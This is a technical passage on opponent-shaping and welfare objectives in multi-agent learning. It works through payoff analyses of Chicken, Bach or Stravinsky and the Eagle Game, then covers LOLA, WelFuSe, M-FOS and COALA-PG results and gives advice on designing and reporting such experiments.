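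Even a selfish driver has some reason to adopt the egalitarian objective in Chicken. Against a greedy leader, a driver earns −1.99 with the egalitarian objective and −100 with the greedy one. Against an egalitarian leader, the driver earns −0.01 with either objective, because the leader swerves 99 per cent of the time and both moves then have the same expected payoff. The greedy objective is better only against a driver who actually follows, where it yields 1 rather than 0.01.

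### Bach or Stravinsky: where the egalitarian objective cannot decide

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Two selfish leaders each go to their favourite concert, sit alone and get nothing. The egalitarian objective gives a leader no reason to choose one concert over the other, because the worse-off player gets 1 at either. Two leaders who break the tie differently also end up alone.

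The fairness objective does break the tie. Let *x* be the row player's probability of choosing Bach. The column player replies with Bach if *x* is above 2/3 and with Stravinsky if it is below. Just below 2/3, the row player expects about 1/3 for itself and 2/3 for the column player, which is the smallest gap it can achieve. The column player reasons the same way about Stravinsky. Each therefore chooses their favourite two-thirds of the time and gets 2/3 on average. This is the mixed equilibrium.

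The payoffs are equal but low. The players meet in only four games out of nine, and each averages 2/3, less than either would get by always giving in to the other. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a better solution, in which the toss of a fair coin that both players can see decides the concert. With these payoffs each player would average 1.5, and neither would gain by ignoring the coin. But this requires a shared signal, and Levi and colleagues' players randomise separately.

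### The Eagle Game: where fairness fails

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 1 | −4, −1 |
| **Defect** | −2, −3 | 2, 3 |

The names of the moves again mean little. Both players want to make the same move, so Cooperate/Cooperate and Defect/Defect are the two pure equilibria. The row player prefers the first and the column player prefers the second. Both have a total payoff of 5, so maximising the total does not favour either one.

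With *x* and *y* as the row and column players' probabilities of cooperating, the expected payoffs are

$$V_1 = 12xy - 6x - 4y + 2, \qquad V_2 = 8xy - 4x - 6y + 3.$$

The column player's best reply is to cooperate when *x* is above 3/4, and the row player's is to cooperate when *y* is above 1/2. When *x* = 3/4 and *y* = 1/2, the players are at a mixed equilibrium where each has an expected payoff of 0.

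Each objective gives the two leaders the following strategies:

| Objective of both players | Row player | Column player | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Cooperates, expecting 4, 1 | Defects, expecting 2, 3 | −4, −1 |
| Fairness | Defects, expecting 2, 3 | Cooperates half the time, expecting 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Egalitarian | Defects, expecting 2, 3 | Defects, expecting 2, 3 | 2, 3 |

These results match the grid searches of Levi and colleagues. The greedy players clash as they do in Bach or Stravinsky. The lower of the two players' payoffs is 1 at Cooperate/Cooperate and 2 at Defect/Defect, so the egalitarian players agree on Defect/Defect.

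Fairness fails because the two players have different ways to make the payoffs equal. The gap between the payoffs is

$$V_1 - V_2 = (2x+1)(2y-1).$$

The column player can make this gap zero by setting *y* to 1/2. The row player cannot, because 2*x* + 1 is never less than 1, so it defects to keep the gap as small as possible. When *y* is 1/2, both payoffs are zero whatever the row player does. The pair is not at an equilibrium, because the column player could get 3 by defecting.

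Defect/Defect is also the column player's favourite outcome, so an egalitarian column player behaves like a greedy one. Only the row player makes a concession. Payoffs of 2 and 3 may therefore come from an egalitarian row player and a greedy column player. To identify an agent's objective, an experimenter can have it lead in both seats. A greedy agent cooperates as the row player and defects as the column player. An egalitarian agent defects in both seats. An agent pursuing fairness defects as the row player and chooses each action with equal probability as the column player.

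### When the players pursue different objectives

Two agents that each follow a sensible objective can do badly together. In the Eagle Game, a greedy row player clashes with an egalitarian column player, and an egalitarian row player gets nothing from a column player that pursues fairness.

Stastny and colleagues called this kind of conflict normative disagreement and tested it in a repeated game with a similar structure. Their version of Bach or Stravinsky pays the two players 4 and 1 at one concert, 2 and 2 at the other, and nothing if they go to different concerts. The first concert gives the higher total payoff, while the second gives more to the player who gets least. They trained agents separately and then paired them, as might happen if two companies each built a negotiating system. Some agents used LOLA, and others used a form of tit-for-tat that cooperates according to a chosen objective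 and punishes departures from it.

In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents from separate training runs generally cooperated. In the concert game, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they had the same objective, and much worse if they had different ones. LOLA agents have no explicit objective beyond their own payoff, but they also failed to coordinate because different training runs settled on different concerts.

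Agents did better when they could accept more than one objective. When such an agent saw that its partner was following another acceptable objective, it chose again at random from its list of acceptable objectives, and it punished only real defection. Coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common. A drawback of this flexibility is that an agent that accepts two objectives ends up following whichever one a stubborn partner insists on.

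### Letting an agent choose its own objective

Levi and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their three games. They know of no single objective that leads to a good equilibrium in every game, so they treat the objective as something to choose. For any objective *w*, they define a Welfare Equilibrium strategy for each player:

$$x_w = \arg\max_x w\big(x,\, y^*(x)\big), \qquad y_w = \arg\max_y w\big(x^*(y),\, y\big).$$

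Here *x*\* and *y*\* are selfish best replies, so the Stackelberg strategy is the greedy case. Despite the name, two Welfare Equilibrium strategies do not always form an equilibrium. The strategies of the fairness players in the Eagle Game are an example.

The idea is meant for non-coincidental games, where the Stackelberg profile is not a Nash equilibrium. These include Chicken, Baby Chicken, Bach or Stravinsky, Tandem, the two-choice Ultimatum Game and the Eagle Game. In each, Levi and colleagues found an objective that improves on what two selfish leaders get.

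Their method for choosing an objective is Welfare Function Search, or WelFuSe. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which an agent must learn by trial which of several options pays best:

1. The agent plays many copies of the game at once and gives each copy an objective at random.
2. In each copy, an opponent-shaping rule pursues that objective for a fixed number of steps, assuming that the other player is selfish.
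3. The agent records its own final payoff in each copy, and all strategies reset.
4. To choose a copy's next objective, the agent draws one finished run at random for each objective and adopts the objective whose run paid most.

Levi and colleagues tested this in Chicken with the greedy, egalitarian and fairness objectives. They used exact LOLA as the shaping rule, with δ = 0.1 and η = 25, and ran 100 copies for three episodes of 1,000 steps. The results are averages over five random seeds. Against a naive learner, the agent soon abandoned the other two objectives for greedy and did as well as ordinary exact LOLA. When two WelFuSe agents met, they abandoned greedy for a mixture of egalitarian and fairness, and ended with equal payoffs. Two ordinary exact LOLA learners crashed. (Willi and colleagues had seen exact LOLA learners swerve at high look-ahead rates, so the crash is not a general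 property of that rule.)

The agent is considerate of the other driver only for strategic reasons. It judges every objective by its own payoff and exploits an opponent that gives way. It also has to experience crashes before it can learn to avoid them. If both agents start with random objectives, about one in nine pairings in the first episode has two greedy drivers. Learning from crashes is acceptable in a simulator, and Levi and colleagues assume that training comes before deployment. But what the agent learns then holds only if later opponents resemble those in training.

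The list of objectives also influences the result. Suppose WelFuSe agents played the Eagle Game and carried out each objective perfectly. The row player would learn to avoid the greedy objective, which earns −4 whenever the column player defects. The column player would learn to avoid the fairness objective, which always earns 0. They would end at Defect/Defect, the outcome that most of the objectives on their lists already pointed to.

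### The result depends on the units

Adding 2 to all the column player's payoffs in the Eagle Game leaves every best reply and equilibrium unchanged. But the payoffs become 4 and 3 for Cooperate/Cooperate and 2 and 5 for Defect/Defect. Egalitarian players therefore switch to Cooperate/Cooperate, where the lower payoff is 3 rather than 2. Adding any amount above 1 has the same effect, as does multiplying the column player's payoffs by any number above 2.

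The failure of fairness can also disappear. The table shows what pairs of players get after each change, with the payoffs converted back to the original units:

| Added to column player's payoffs | Greedy | Egalitarian | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4, −1 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| 0 | −4, −1 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | −4, −1 | 4, 1 | 1.67, 0 |
| 3 | −4, −1 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |

Only the greedy result stays the same. The egalitarian result depends on the zero point of the column player's payoffs, and in two of the four rows fairness does just as well. WelFuSe has the same weakness. The units do not affect which objective an agent selects, because it compares only its own payoffs, but they do affect what the egalitarian and fairness objectives recommend. Adding 2 would move the expected result from Defect/Defect to Cooperate/Cooperate.

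As a remedy, Levi and colleagues rescale payoffs based on what each player loses when both try to lead. A player's Stackelberg baseline is the payoff it expects as a leader. Its arrogance penalty is that baseline minus what it gets when both lead. In Chicken, each driver has a baseline of 1 and gets −100 when both lead, so the penalty is 101. In the Eagle Game, the row player expects 4 and gets −4, a penalty of 8, while the column player expects 3 and gets −1, a penalty of 4.

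The remedy subtracts the baseline from each player's payoff and divides by the size of the penalty:

$$\bar V_1 = \frac{V_1 - 4}{8}, \qquad \bar V_2 = \frac{V_2 - 3}{4}.$$

Subtraction alone would leave the two equilibria tied under the egalitarian objective. Each player gets 2 less than its baseline at the equilibrium it likes less, so the lower score is −2 at both. Division changes the lower score to −0.5 at Cooperate/Cooperate and −0.25 at Defect/Defect, so egalitarian players choose Defect/Defect whatever the units.

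If both players pursue fairness by minimising the gap between their rescaled payoffs, the row player cooperates three-quarters of the time and the column player one-quarter. In the original units, the row player gets −1.25, which is worse than before, and the column player gets 0. The Eagle Game therefore does separate the two objectives, provided the players use the rescaled versions.

### Is the remedy enough?

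Rescaling solves the problem of units, but it also builds in a judgement about who should give way. In the Eagle Game, either player loses 2 by accepting the other's favourite equilibrium. The rescaled objective counts that loss as smaller for the player with the larger penalty, so the player who would suffer more from a clash concedes. If the column player's payoff at Cooperate/Defect fell from −1 to below −5, its penalty would exceed 8 and the objective would switch to Cooperate/Cooperate. The switch is not inconsistent, because the lower payoff changes the strategic situation. But it favours the player with more bargaining power, which many people would not expect from an objective called egalitarian.

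The remedy also leaves Bach or Stravinsky unsolved. Both players have a baseline of 2 and a penalty of 2, so rescaling treats them alike and the tie remains. Without rescaling, adding even 0.01 to one player's payoffs would break the tie in the other player's favour, which is not much better. When the Stackelberg profile is an equilibrium, the penalties are zero, so dividing by them is impossible. Levi and colleagues then use subtraction alone, which yields that profile but does not remove the dependence on scale.

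Bargaining theory has older answers to the same problem. Stastny and colleagues compare four welfare functions and list two that do not depend on the units: the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky functions. Both measure gains from a disagreement point, meaning what the players get if bargaining fails. The Nash function multiplies the two gains:

$$w_{\text{Nash}} = (V_1 - d_1)(V_2 - d_2).$$

In the Eagle Game, 0 is a natural disagreement point because each player can guarantee itself an average of 0 and no more. The row player guarantees this by cooperating one-third of the time, and the column player by cooperating half the time. The product of the players' gains over this point is 4 × 1 = 4 at Cooperate/Cooperate and 2 × 3 = 6 at Defect/Defect, so this function also selects Defect/Defect. Adding a constant to one player's payoffs moves that player's disagreement point by the same amount, and multiplying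 them scales both products equally.

Under the Nash function, raising the payoffs of some outcomes can leave a player worse off. The Kalai–Smorodinsky function avoids this, but its choice between two outcomes can depend on a third that nobody picks. None of the four functions has all the properties that Stastny and colleagues list.

Risk dominance is another way to choose, and it does not compare the players' welfare. It favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure of each other. Van Damme and Hurkens (1996) use it in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* to study a market where either of two firms could commit to a quantity first. They conclude that the firm with lower costs will lead, because committing is riskier for the firm with higher costs. To apply risk dominance to a two-by-two game, we multiply what each player would lose by being the only one to leave an equilibrium,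 and choose the equilibrium with the larger product. The product is 6 × 2 = 12 at Cooperate/Cooperate and 6 × 6 = 36 at Defect/Defect, so this method also selects Defect/Defect, and the units again make no difference.

The case for Defect/Defect is therefore stronger than the original egalitarian comparison suggests, but it does not depend on caring about the worse-off player, since two selfish players who wanted to avoid risk would also have reason to choose it. Asking only that agents reach an equilibrium would not settle which outcome they should pursue either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example where the equilibrium has a total payoff of 2 and another outcome has 6, so a designer who asks for equilibrium implicitly chooses the lower total. In the Eagle Game, the same request allows both pure equilibria and a mixed one with a payoff of zero.

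### Using the Eagle Game with learning agents

Levi and colleagues, who introduced the Eagle Game, report no learning runs in it, and nobody else seems to have used it. Later studies have chosen more familiar games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, for example, used repeated versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Matching Pennies, Chicken and the Stag Hunt. Anyone who runs learners in the Eagle Game has no published results to compare with, but can predict some of what should happen because the payoffs are simple.

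The baseline is a pair of naive learners, whose gradients are 12*y* − 6 for the row player and 8*x* − 6 for the column player. If they start from points drawn uniformly from the square and adjust their probabilities directly in small steps, about 70 per cent of pairs reach Defect/Defect and 30 per cent reach Cooperate/Cooperate. Reaching Defect/Defect in most runs is therefore not evidence that a method favours the worse-off player.

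LOLA learners can also end at the clash. For the row player, the full LOLA gradient is

$$12y - 6 + \eta\,(192x - 104).$$

At Cooperate/Defect the naive part is −6, which pushes the row player to give way. The rest, 88η, arises because the row player expects its cooperation to draw the column player towards cooperating. Once η is above about 0.07, this second part is larger and the row player stays where it is. The column player stays for the same reason, so their payoffs remain −4 and −1. At these rates, LOLA learners that start near Defect/Cooperate also stay there, although neither player wants that outcome.

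The dependence on units can serve as a test. Adding 2 to the column player's payoffs leaves the gradients of naive and LOLA learners unchanged. As column player, a greedy leader keeps defecting, an egalitarian leader switches to cooperating, and a leader pursuing fairness raises its chance of cooperating from 1/2 to 5/6. An egalitarian agent that uses the rescaled payoffs would also keep defecting, so the test would not distinguish it from a greedy one.

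## Running the experiment and reading its results

An experimenter should solve the game on paper before running any agents, so that each possible result already has a meaning. Take the version of Chicken that Hutter used:

| | Swerve | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Straight** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

There are two pure equilibria, in which one driver swerves and gets 0 while the other goes straight and gets 40. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver swerves three-quarters of the time and has an expected payoff of 22.5. Their total payoff is highest when both swerve, but then each would rather go straight. Two naive learners end at one of the pure equilibria, so their average payoff is 20. A new method has therefore improved on naive learning if it averages close to 30, but not if it averages 20.

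### Setting up the learners

The experimenter then decides which numbers the learners adjust. This choice changes what the look-ahead rate means. Suppose the other player acts with probability *y*. A Taylor LOLA learner that works with log-odds moves in the same direction as one that works with raw probabilities and a look-ahead rate of

$$\eta_{\text{raw}} = \eta\,\big[y(1-y)\big]^2.$$

Since *y*(1 − *y*) is never more than 1/4, adjusting log-odds instead of raw probabilities divides the equivalent raw rate by at least 16. In the Stag Hunt of Levi and colleagues, with both hunters at one half and η = 0.1, LOLA learners that adjust raw probabilities move towards stag, while those that adjust log-odds have an equivalent raw rate of 0.006 and move towards hare. They would need η above 0.53 to move towards stag.

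Whether LOLA finds tit-for-tat also depends on how the agents' strategies are parameterized. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) applied an invertible transformation to each agent's five parameters. Every strategy was still available, but LOLA no longer learned tit-for-tat. The paper proposes a version of LOLA whose ideal form is unaffected by such changes.

Starting points matter for the same reason as in the Stag Hunts compared earlier. Hutter drew the starting log-odds in Chicken from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1, which puts 95 per cent of starting probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55. Willi and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1.0, which widens that range to between 0.12 and 0.88. If two naive learners adjust their log-odds in small steps in the Stag Hunt of Levi and colleagues, they end up playing stag in about 17 per cent of runs with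 the wider distribution and almost never with the narrower one.

The experimenter must also decide how much the agents remember. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) ran Chicken with a crash payoff of −10, once with agents that had no memory and once with agents that remembered the last two rounds. Without memory, most pairs settled on one driver swerving and the other going straight. With memory, many pairs randomised between the two moves, and their chances of swerving clustered around 80 and 60 per cent.

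### Sweeping the look-ahead rate

No single look-ahead rate gives a fair comparison. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma of Willi and colleagues, every method defected when the look-ahead rate was 0.03, which alone would suggest that shaping makes no difference. But at a rate of 1.0, LOLA and SOS found tit-for-tat, COLA came close to the best possible total, competitive gradient descent still defected, and higher-order LOLA diverged.

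In Matching Pennies, LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge at a rate of 10, while COLA converged faster than it did at lower rates. A rate of 10 is less extreme than it looks because the players adjust log-odds. Near the equilibrium, it is equivalent to a rate of about 0.6 applied directly to the probabilities.

The threshold for a high rate varies by game. Higher-order LOLA's predictions start to get worse instead of better at a rate between 0.01 and 0.05 in Chicken, but between 1 and 5 in Matching Pennies. A rate of 0.5 is therefore high for Chicken but low for Matching Pennies.

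These sweeps also change two things at once, because Willi and colleagues use the same number for the look-ahead rate η and the learner's own step δ. They prove, for example, that LOLA and SOS diverge in the Hamiltonian game at any rate above 1. For LOLA with separate rates, each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by

$$(1-2\delta\eta)^2+\delta^2.$$

With δ = η = 2 this is 53, and the players diverge. Reducing δ to 0.1 lowers it to 0.37, and they converge quickly. A long look-ahead therefore does no harm in this game if the steps are small. Hutter avoided the confusion by fixing δ at 1 and trying seven values of η from 0.1 to 100.

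### Why exact LOLA swerves in one paper and crashes in another

The two papers with opposite results for exact LOLA in Chicken use the same payoffs, with −100 for each driver in a crash, but their settings are very different:

| Source | Version of LOLA | Own step δ | Look-ahead rate η | Result in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willi and colleagues | Taylor | 0.5 | 0.5 | Crash |
| Willi and colleagues | Exact | 0.5 | 0.5 | Swerve |
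| Levi and colleagues | Exact | 0.1 | 25 | Crash |

The first two rows differ only in the approximation. Suppose both drivers start with a one-half probability of swerving and adjust their log-odds. Taylor LOLA extrapolates the other driver's response linearly, as if a probability could rise without limit. Its gradient is −66, so a single step lowers the driver's log-odds by 33 and the probability of swerving falls below one in a hundred trillion. At that point the gradient is practically zero, so the driver never recovers.

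Exact LOLA uses the log-odds formula to calculate the effect of the assumed step, and the other driver's predicted chance of swerving stops at 99.8 per cent. The gradient is only −0.54. Both drivers still become more likely to go straight at first, but the gradient reverses after about ten steps, once each swerves less than about 5.5 per cent of the time. Near that point, any small difference between the drivers grows, so one of them can give way.

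With the settings of Levi and colleagues, each driver expects that the other will almost certainly swerve, until both swerve only about 0.2 per cent of the time. If these drivers also adjust log-odds, they need more than 2,000 steps to fall to that probability from one half. After 1,000 steps, each would swerve about 1 per cent of the time and have an expected payoff of −98. The two reports are therefore compatible. The drivers crash because the look-ahead rate is 250 times the size of each driver's own step, and a longer run might end differently.

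### Agents that can predict each other

In Hutter's experiments with mutual prediction, an agent may predict the other's move against it before acting, and respond to that prediction. If both always did this, the predictions would never end, so each agent must act without predicting at least once in a thousand times. Let *s* be the chance that agent A predicts, *u* its chance of cooperating when it does not, and *m* and *n* its chances of cooperating after it predicts cooperation and defection. Then

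$$c_A = (1-s)\,u + s\,\big[\,m\,c_B + n\,(1-c_B)\,\big],$$

where *c*_A and *c*_B are the two agents' overall chances of cooperating. A matching equation holds for agent B.

One good strategy is to copy the predicted move and cooperate when not predicting (*s* = 0.999, *u* = *m* = 1, *n* = 0). Two agents using this strategy always cooperate with each other. Against an agent that always defects, a copier cooperates only 0.1% of the time. Prediction thus lets an agent reciprocate within a single round, as tit-for-tat does over many rounds.

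Hutter ran this 100 times at each look-ahead rate, for 1,000 learning steps per run, in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players get 30 each if both cooperate and 10 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 40 and the cooperator gets 0. At the lowest rates, LOLA learners behaved like naive ones and defected. Near η = 3 they almost always cooperated. At higher rates cooperation was still the most common result, but it was less certain. SOS learners did much the same.

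A 200-step run would have been too short to show the difference between naive and LOLA learners. When Hutter started naive learners close to the copying strategy, they cooperated for a few hundred steps before cooperation began to decline. Against a copier that sometimes makes mistakes, an agent gets a slightly higher reward by always cooperating than by copying. But once one agent always cooperates, the other has less reason to cooperate. LOLA learners kept cooperating for all 1,000 steps because each took into account that becoming too forgiving would encourage the other to defect.

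In Chicken, prediction helped much less. At some intermediate rates, exact LOLA learners often both swerved, while exact SOS learners did no better than naive ones. At a high rate, first-order LOLA and SOS learners went straight and got −30 each, the worst possible outcome. SOS failed to prevent this because it checks shaping against the LookAhead gradient. When both drivers go straight, each predicts that the other will start swerving, so the LookAhead gradient can itself point towards going straight.

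### The choice of algorithm is also a game

The people who deploy learning agents have a choice of their own to make, and its result depends on what others deploy. Hutter paired exact LOLA learners with different look-ahead rates in Chicken, still with predictions allowed. The table gives the row learner's average payoff after training:

| | Against η = 1 | Against η = 3 | Against η = 10 | Against η = 30 |
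|---|---|---|---|---|
| **η = 1** | 22.5 | 9.8 | 40.0 | 39.6 |
| **η = 3** | 33.0 | 21.2 | 39.4 | 38.8 |
| **η = 10** | 0.0 | 1.0 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| **η = 30** | 0.4 | 1.2 | 29.4 | 19.7 |

When each learner plays a copy of itself, learners at all four rates earn about 20, and the differences are within the margin of error, so self-play gives a developer no reason to prefer one rate. When learners with different rates play each other, the one with η = 3 beats all three rivals, and the one with η = 10 loses to all three. No rate does clearly better than η = 3 against any opponent, so a self-interested developer would choose η = 3.

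If both developers reason this way, each gets about 21, although each would get 30 if both agents swerved. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same reasoning also leads to rates near 3, but each side gets 29.8 out of a possible 30. In Tandem, developers would choose LOLA over SOS, and both would end up worse off. Each algorithm should therefore be tested against naive learners, copies of itself and rival algorithms, and a table of all the pairings is more useful than a ranking.

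### Results that mislead

The average payoff over many runs can be a value that no run produced. In Hutter's Chicken experiment, two learners with η = 10 averaged 19.9, with a margin of error of 4.0. Hutter's margins are twice the standard error over 100 runs, so the standard deviation of the payoffs was about 20, as it would be if half the runs ended at 0 and half at 40. For η = 1, the average of 22.5 exactly matches the payoff at the mixed equilibrium, but the standard deviation was about 18, whereas pairs that had settled at that equilibrium would all have had the same expected payoff. A histogram of the payoffs would show whether the runs clustered near the average or split between different outcomes.

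You can't see an unequal split in the total payoff, and you can miss it even if you average each player's payoff over runs. In the Chicken game of Willi and colleagues, each driver averages zero if both always swerve, but also if only one swerves in each run and chance decides which. It is better to record the higher and lower payoffs in each run and average each over the runs. Hutter did this for the Prisoner's Dilemma with η = 1 and got averages of 29.2 and 28.7, so neither agent was exploiting the other much.

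Payoffs can also be close to their equilibrium values when the strategies are far from equilibrium. Waldner and colleagues paired reward-maximising learners with agents that follow a psychological model of human choice. In repeated Matching Pennies, some of the agents played one side about nine times in ten, yet the payoffs stayed almost even. This happens because if one player shows heads half the time, both players' average payoffs are the same whatever the other does.

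A better measure asks how much each player could gain by switching to a best reply:

$$\text{gap} = \Big[\max_{x'} V_1(x',y) - V_1(x,y)\Big] + \Big[\max_{y'} V_2(x,y') - V_2(x,y)\Big].$$

The gap is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In Matching Pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, suppose the row player shows heads 90 per cent of the time and the column player half the time. Both players average zero, as they would at equilibrium, but the gap is 0.8 because the column player could average that much by always showing tails. In Tandem, LOLA settles at *s* = 4/3, where each rider could gain 1/9 by easing off alone.

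The gap needs to appear beside the payoffs because it does not measure whether the outcome is good. Two hunters who both chase hare have a gap of zero, even though both would do better hunting stag together. Two drivers who both swerve avoid a crash but have a positive gap, because either could gain by driving straight while the other swerves.

### One named game or many sampled ones?

A single game is enough to show that a method can fail. To find out how often it fails, an experimenter can draw many random payoff tables with the same structure. For the Stag Hunt, one simple way is to draw four random numbers between 0 and 1 and assign them, from highest to lowest, as the payoffs for stag together, hare alone, hare together and stag alone.

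With this method, the tipping point *p*\* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the sample covers easy and hard Stag Hunts evenly. Naive learners that adjust raw probabilities from uniformly drawn starting points reach stag in half the runs across such a sample, far more often than in the versions of Levi and colleagues or Qiao and colleagues. Plotting success against *p*\* would also show where a new learning method helps.

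In *Epistemic Social Learning*, Shukla, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) used sampled games to test learners whose opponents change their behaviour. They drew 60 three-choice games in each of three families (cooperative, coordination and adversarial) and kept four from each family that differed enough from one another. Every method then played the same 12 games with the same 10 random seeds. The score was the gap between the best reply's payoff and the learner's payoff after its opponents changed, so lower was better.

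Shukla and colleagues' own method lost 163 on average, and the runner-up, Online EM, lost 187. But their method had the lowest loss of the four in only eight of the 12 games. One adversarial game accounts for 72 per cent of its lead over Online EM, and without that game the lead shrinks from 24 points to about 7. Readers can see this because the team published the result for every game, which matters as much as the sampling.

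Sampling also does not protect against choosing settings after seeing the results. In a separate comparison, Shukla and colleagues tuned their method and a rival on three seeds and then tested both on seven new ones. Researchers can take the same precaution with look-ahead rates by choosing each method's rate on one set of runs and reporting its performance on another.

### What to report

- The full payoff table or formulas, with the equilibria, the best total and the result for naive learners.
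- What the parameters are (raw probabilities or log-odds), how much the agents remember, and the distribution of starting points.
- The exact update rule, including whether it uses a Taylor approximation, and δ and η as separate numbers.
- Results over a range of η, with the number of runs and learning steps and a check that longer runs do not change the outcome.
- A table of pairings that includes naive learners, self-play and rival algorithms.
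- For each pairing, both players' payoffs, their total and difference, and the gap from equilibrium.
- A plot of the individual runs, or the share that ended at each outcome.
- If the games are sampled, how they were drawn and the result for each one.

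## Testing whether a result carries over to larger environments

A well-run experiment can still give a result that depends on the game being small. Tandem, the two-choice Ultimatum Game, the Eagle Game and most of their relatives share five assumptions:

- There are only two players.
- Each player knows both players' payoffs.
- Each player can read the other's parameters and work out the other's next learning step.
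- Each player makes a single decision, or repeats the same one.
- Players have nothing to perceive and need no skill, so choosing to cooperate is the same as cooperating.

Researchers have dropped every one of these assumptions in some experiment, but they usually keep at least one of the others.

### Shaping without the other player's gradients

LOLA has to know how the other player learns, while M-FOS finds out by trial and error. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) built a second game on top of the first. Each move in the upper game is a choice of strategy for a whole episode of the lower game. The other player learns from that episode, and M-FOS then chooses again. It maximises its total payoff over *T* episodes,

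$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} V_1\big(\theta_1^{(t)}, \theta_2^{(t)}\big),$$

with *T* = 100 in the matrix games. M-FOS can therefore give up payoff early if this makes the other player easier to exploit later.

M-FOS averaged −0.51 per round against a naive learner in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, while the naive learner averaged −2.14, which is worse than the payoff for mutual defection. LOLA averaged only −1.30 against the same opponent. Two M-FOS agents averaged −1.01 each, close to the payoff for full cooperation, when they trained with naive learners at first and these were gradually replaced with other M-FOS agents.

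M-FOS also beat LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, but only when it was trained with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best of many candidates. When M-FOS was trained with PPO, the two cooperated, and M-FOS scored −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS both ways, and their main table gives the better result for each pairing.

In Chicken, LOLA beat M-FOS 0.87 to −0.94. LOLA usually went straight after a single update, and M-FOS, which started from a random strategy, did best by swerving. When M-FOS could choose its opening strategy, it won 0.5 to −1.5, so committing first was more useful here than looking further ahead.

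M-FOS does not need the other player's gradients, but in these matrix games it still receives the other player's exact strategy as an input. Lee and colleagues removed that input too. Their method, DUOS (Discovered Update Rule for Opponent Shaping), is a neural network that acts as a learning rule. After each 20-round match, it takes the agent's own record of play and payoff table and outputs a change to the agent's log-odds of cooperating in each situation.

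Over 50 matches of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a naive learner's cooperation rate against DUOS rose from about half to 92.9 per cent, while DUOS's own rate ended at 16.4 per cent. To check the cause, Lee and colleagues had DUOS play its final strategy from the first match onwards. The naive learner then cooperated 14.1 per cent of the time. DUOS therefore exploited the learner through how it changed its strategy over time. When two copies of DUOS played each other, they cooperated in 99.8 per cent of their final rounds.

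### Who the agents train with

These methods do not require the other player's learning rule after training. But the agents learn to shape another player's learning by training with particular kinds of learner, and the mix of training partners affects whether the agents cooperate.

*Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) explains why cooperation between shaping agents depends on the partners they train with. In the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a shaping agent that trains only against naive learners learns to extort them. When two such agents meet, each one's extortion pushes the other to cooperate more, until both cooperate. But shaping agents that train only with each other from the start stay at mutual defection, because they never see how a partner's learning responds to their own behaviour. Groups that included both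 naive learners and shaping agents reached cooperation.

The same explanation applies to LOLA, which simulates a naive learner that starts from the other player's current parameters. After a few simulated steps, this learner still resembles the real opponent, and two LOLA learners cooperate. After 20 steps, it no longer resembles the opponent, so both players try to extort a naive learner they aren't facing, and their payoffs fall.

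Meulemans and colleagues also found a flaw in the M-FOS training rule that exact calculations had hidden. A practical learner updates from a batch of *B* games played in parallel. One action in one game has only a small effect on that update, but the update changes all *B* games in later episodes. Their method, COALA-PG, therefore multiplies the gradient for an action in game *b* by

$$\frac1B\left(R^{\,b}_{\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} R^{\,b'}_{\text{later}}\right),$$

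where *R*_now is what the agent earns in the rest of the current episode and *R*_later is what it earns in later ones. The M-FOS rule gives too much weight to the current episode. With the same neural network and a mixed training group, COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other and agents using the M-FOS rule defected. Lu and colleagues could not have seen this in their matrix games, where they calculated payoffs exactly instead of sampling them.

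More recent work suggests that agents can learn to cooperate without a special shaping method. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used ordinary reinforcement learning to train agents with memory, half the time against other learning agents and half against random fixed strategies. The agents had to work out what kind of partner they faced and adapt within the game. This adaptation made them vulnerable to extortion, and cooperation again emerged from the pressure to extort each other.

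The effect disappeared if the agents either knew from the start whom they were facing or trained without the fixed strategies. In both cases, they ended at mutual defection. All of these experiments used the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, so they relax the assumption about access to the other player but still use a small game.

### The Coin Game and what it fails to test

The Coin Game is the usual next step up from the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players, red and blue, move around a small grid with red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If both players take every coin they can reach, they average zero. They do best when each collects only its own colour.

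Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) tested this game in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. Their method, Shaper, simplifies M-FOS into a single neural network that keeps its memory between episodes, so it can track how the other player is learning. They compared it with the Good Shepherd, an earlier method that uses only the current state.

Memory was decisive in repeated Matching Pennies, where Shaper won 0.9 per round from a naive learner and the Good Shepherd won nothing. In the Coin Game, however, the Good Shepherd did at least as well as Shaper. The table gives each method's payoff per episode, followed by its naive partner's:

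| Method | Coin Game | Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 4.63, −3.35 | 22.44, 21.49 |
| Good Shepherd | 5.44, −4.17 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| M-FOS, evolutionary training | 3.13, 2.27 | 15.49, 23.88 |
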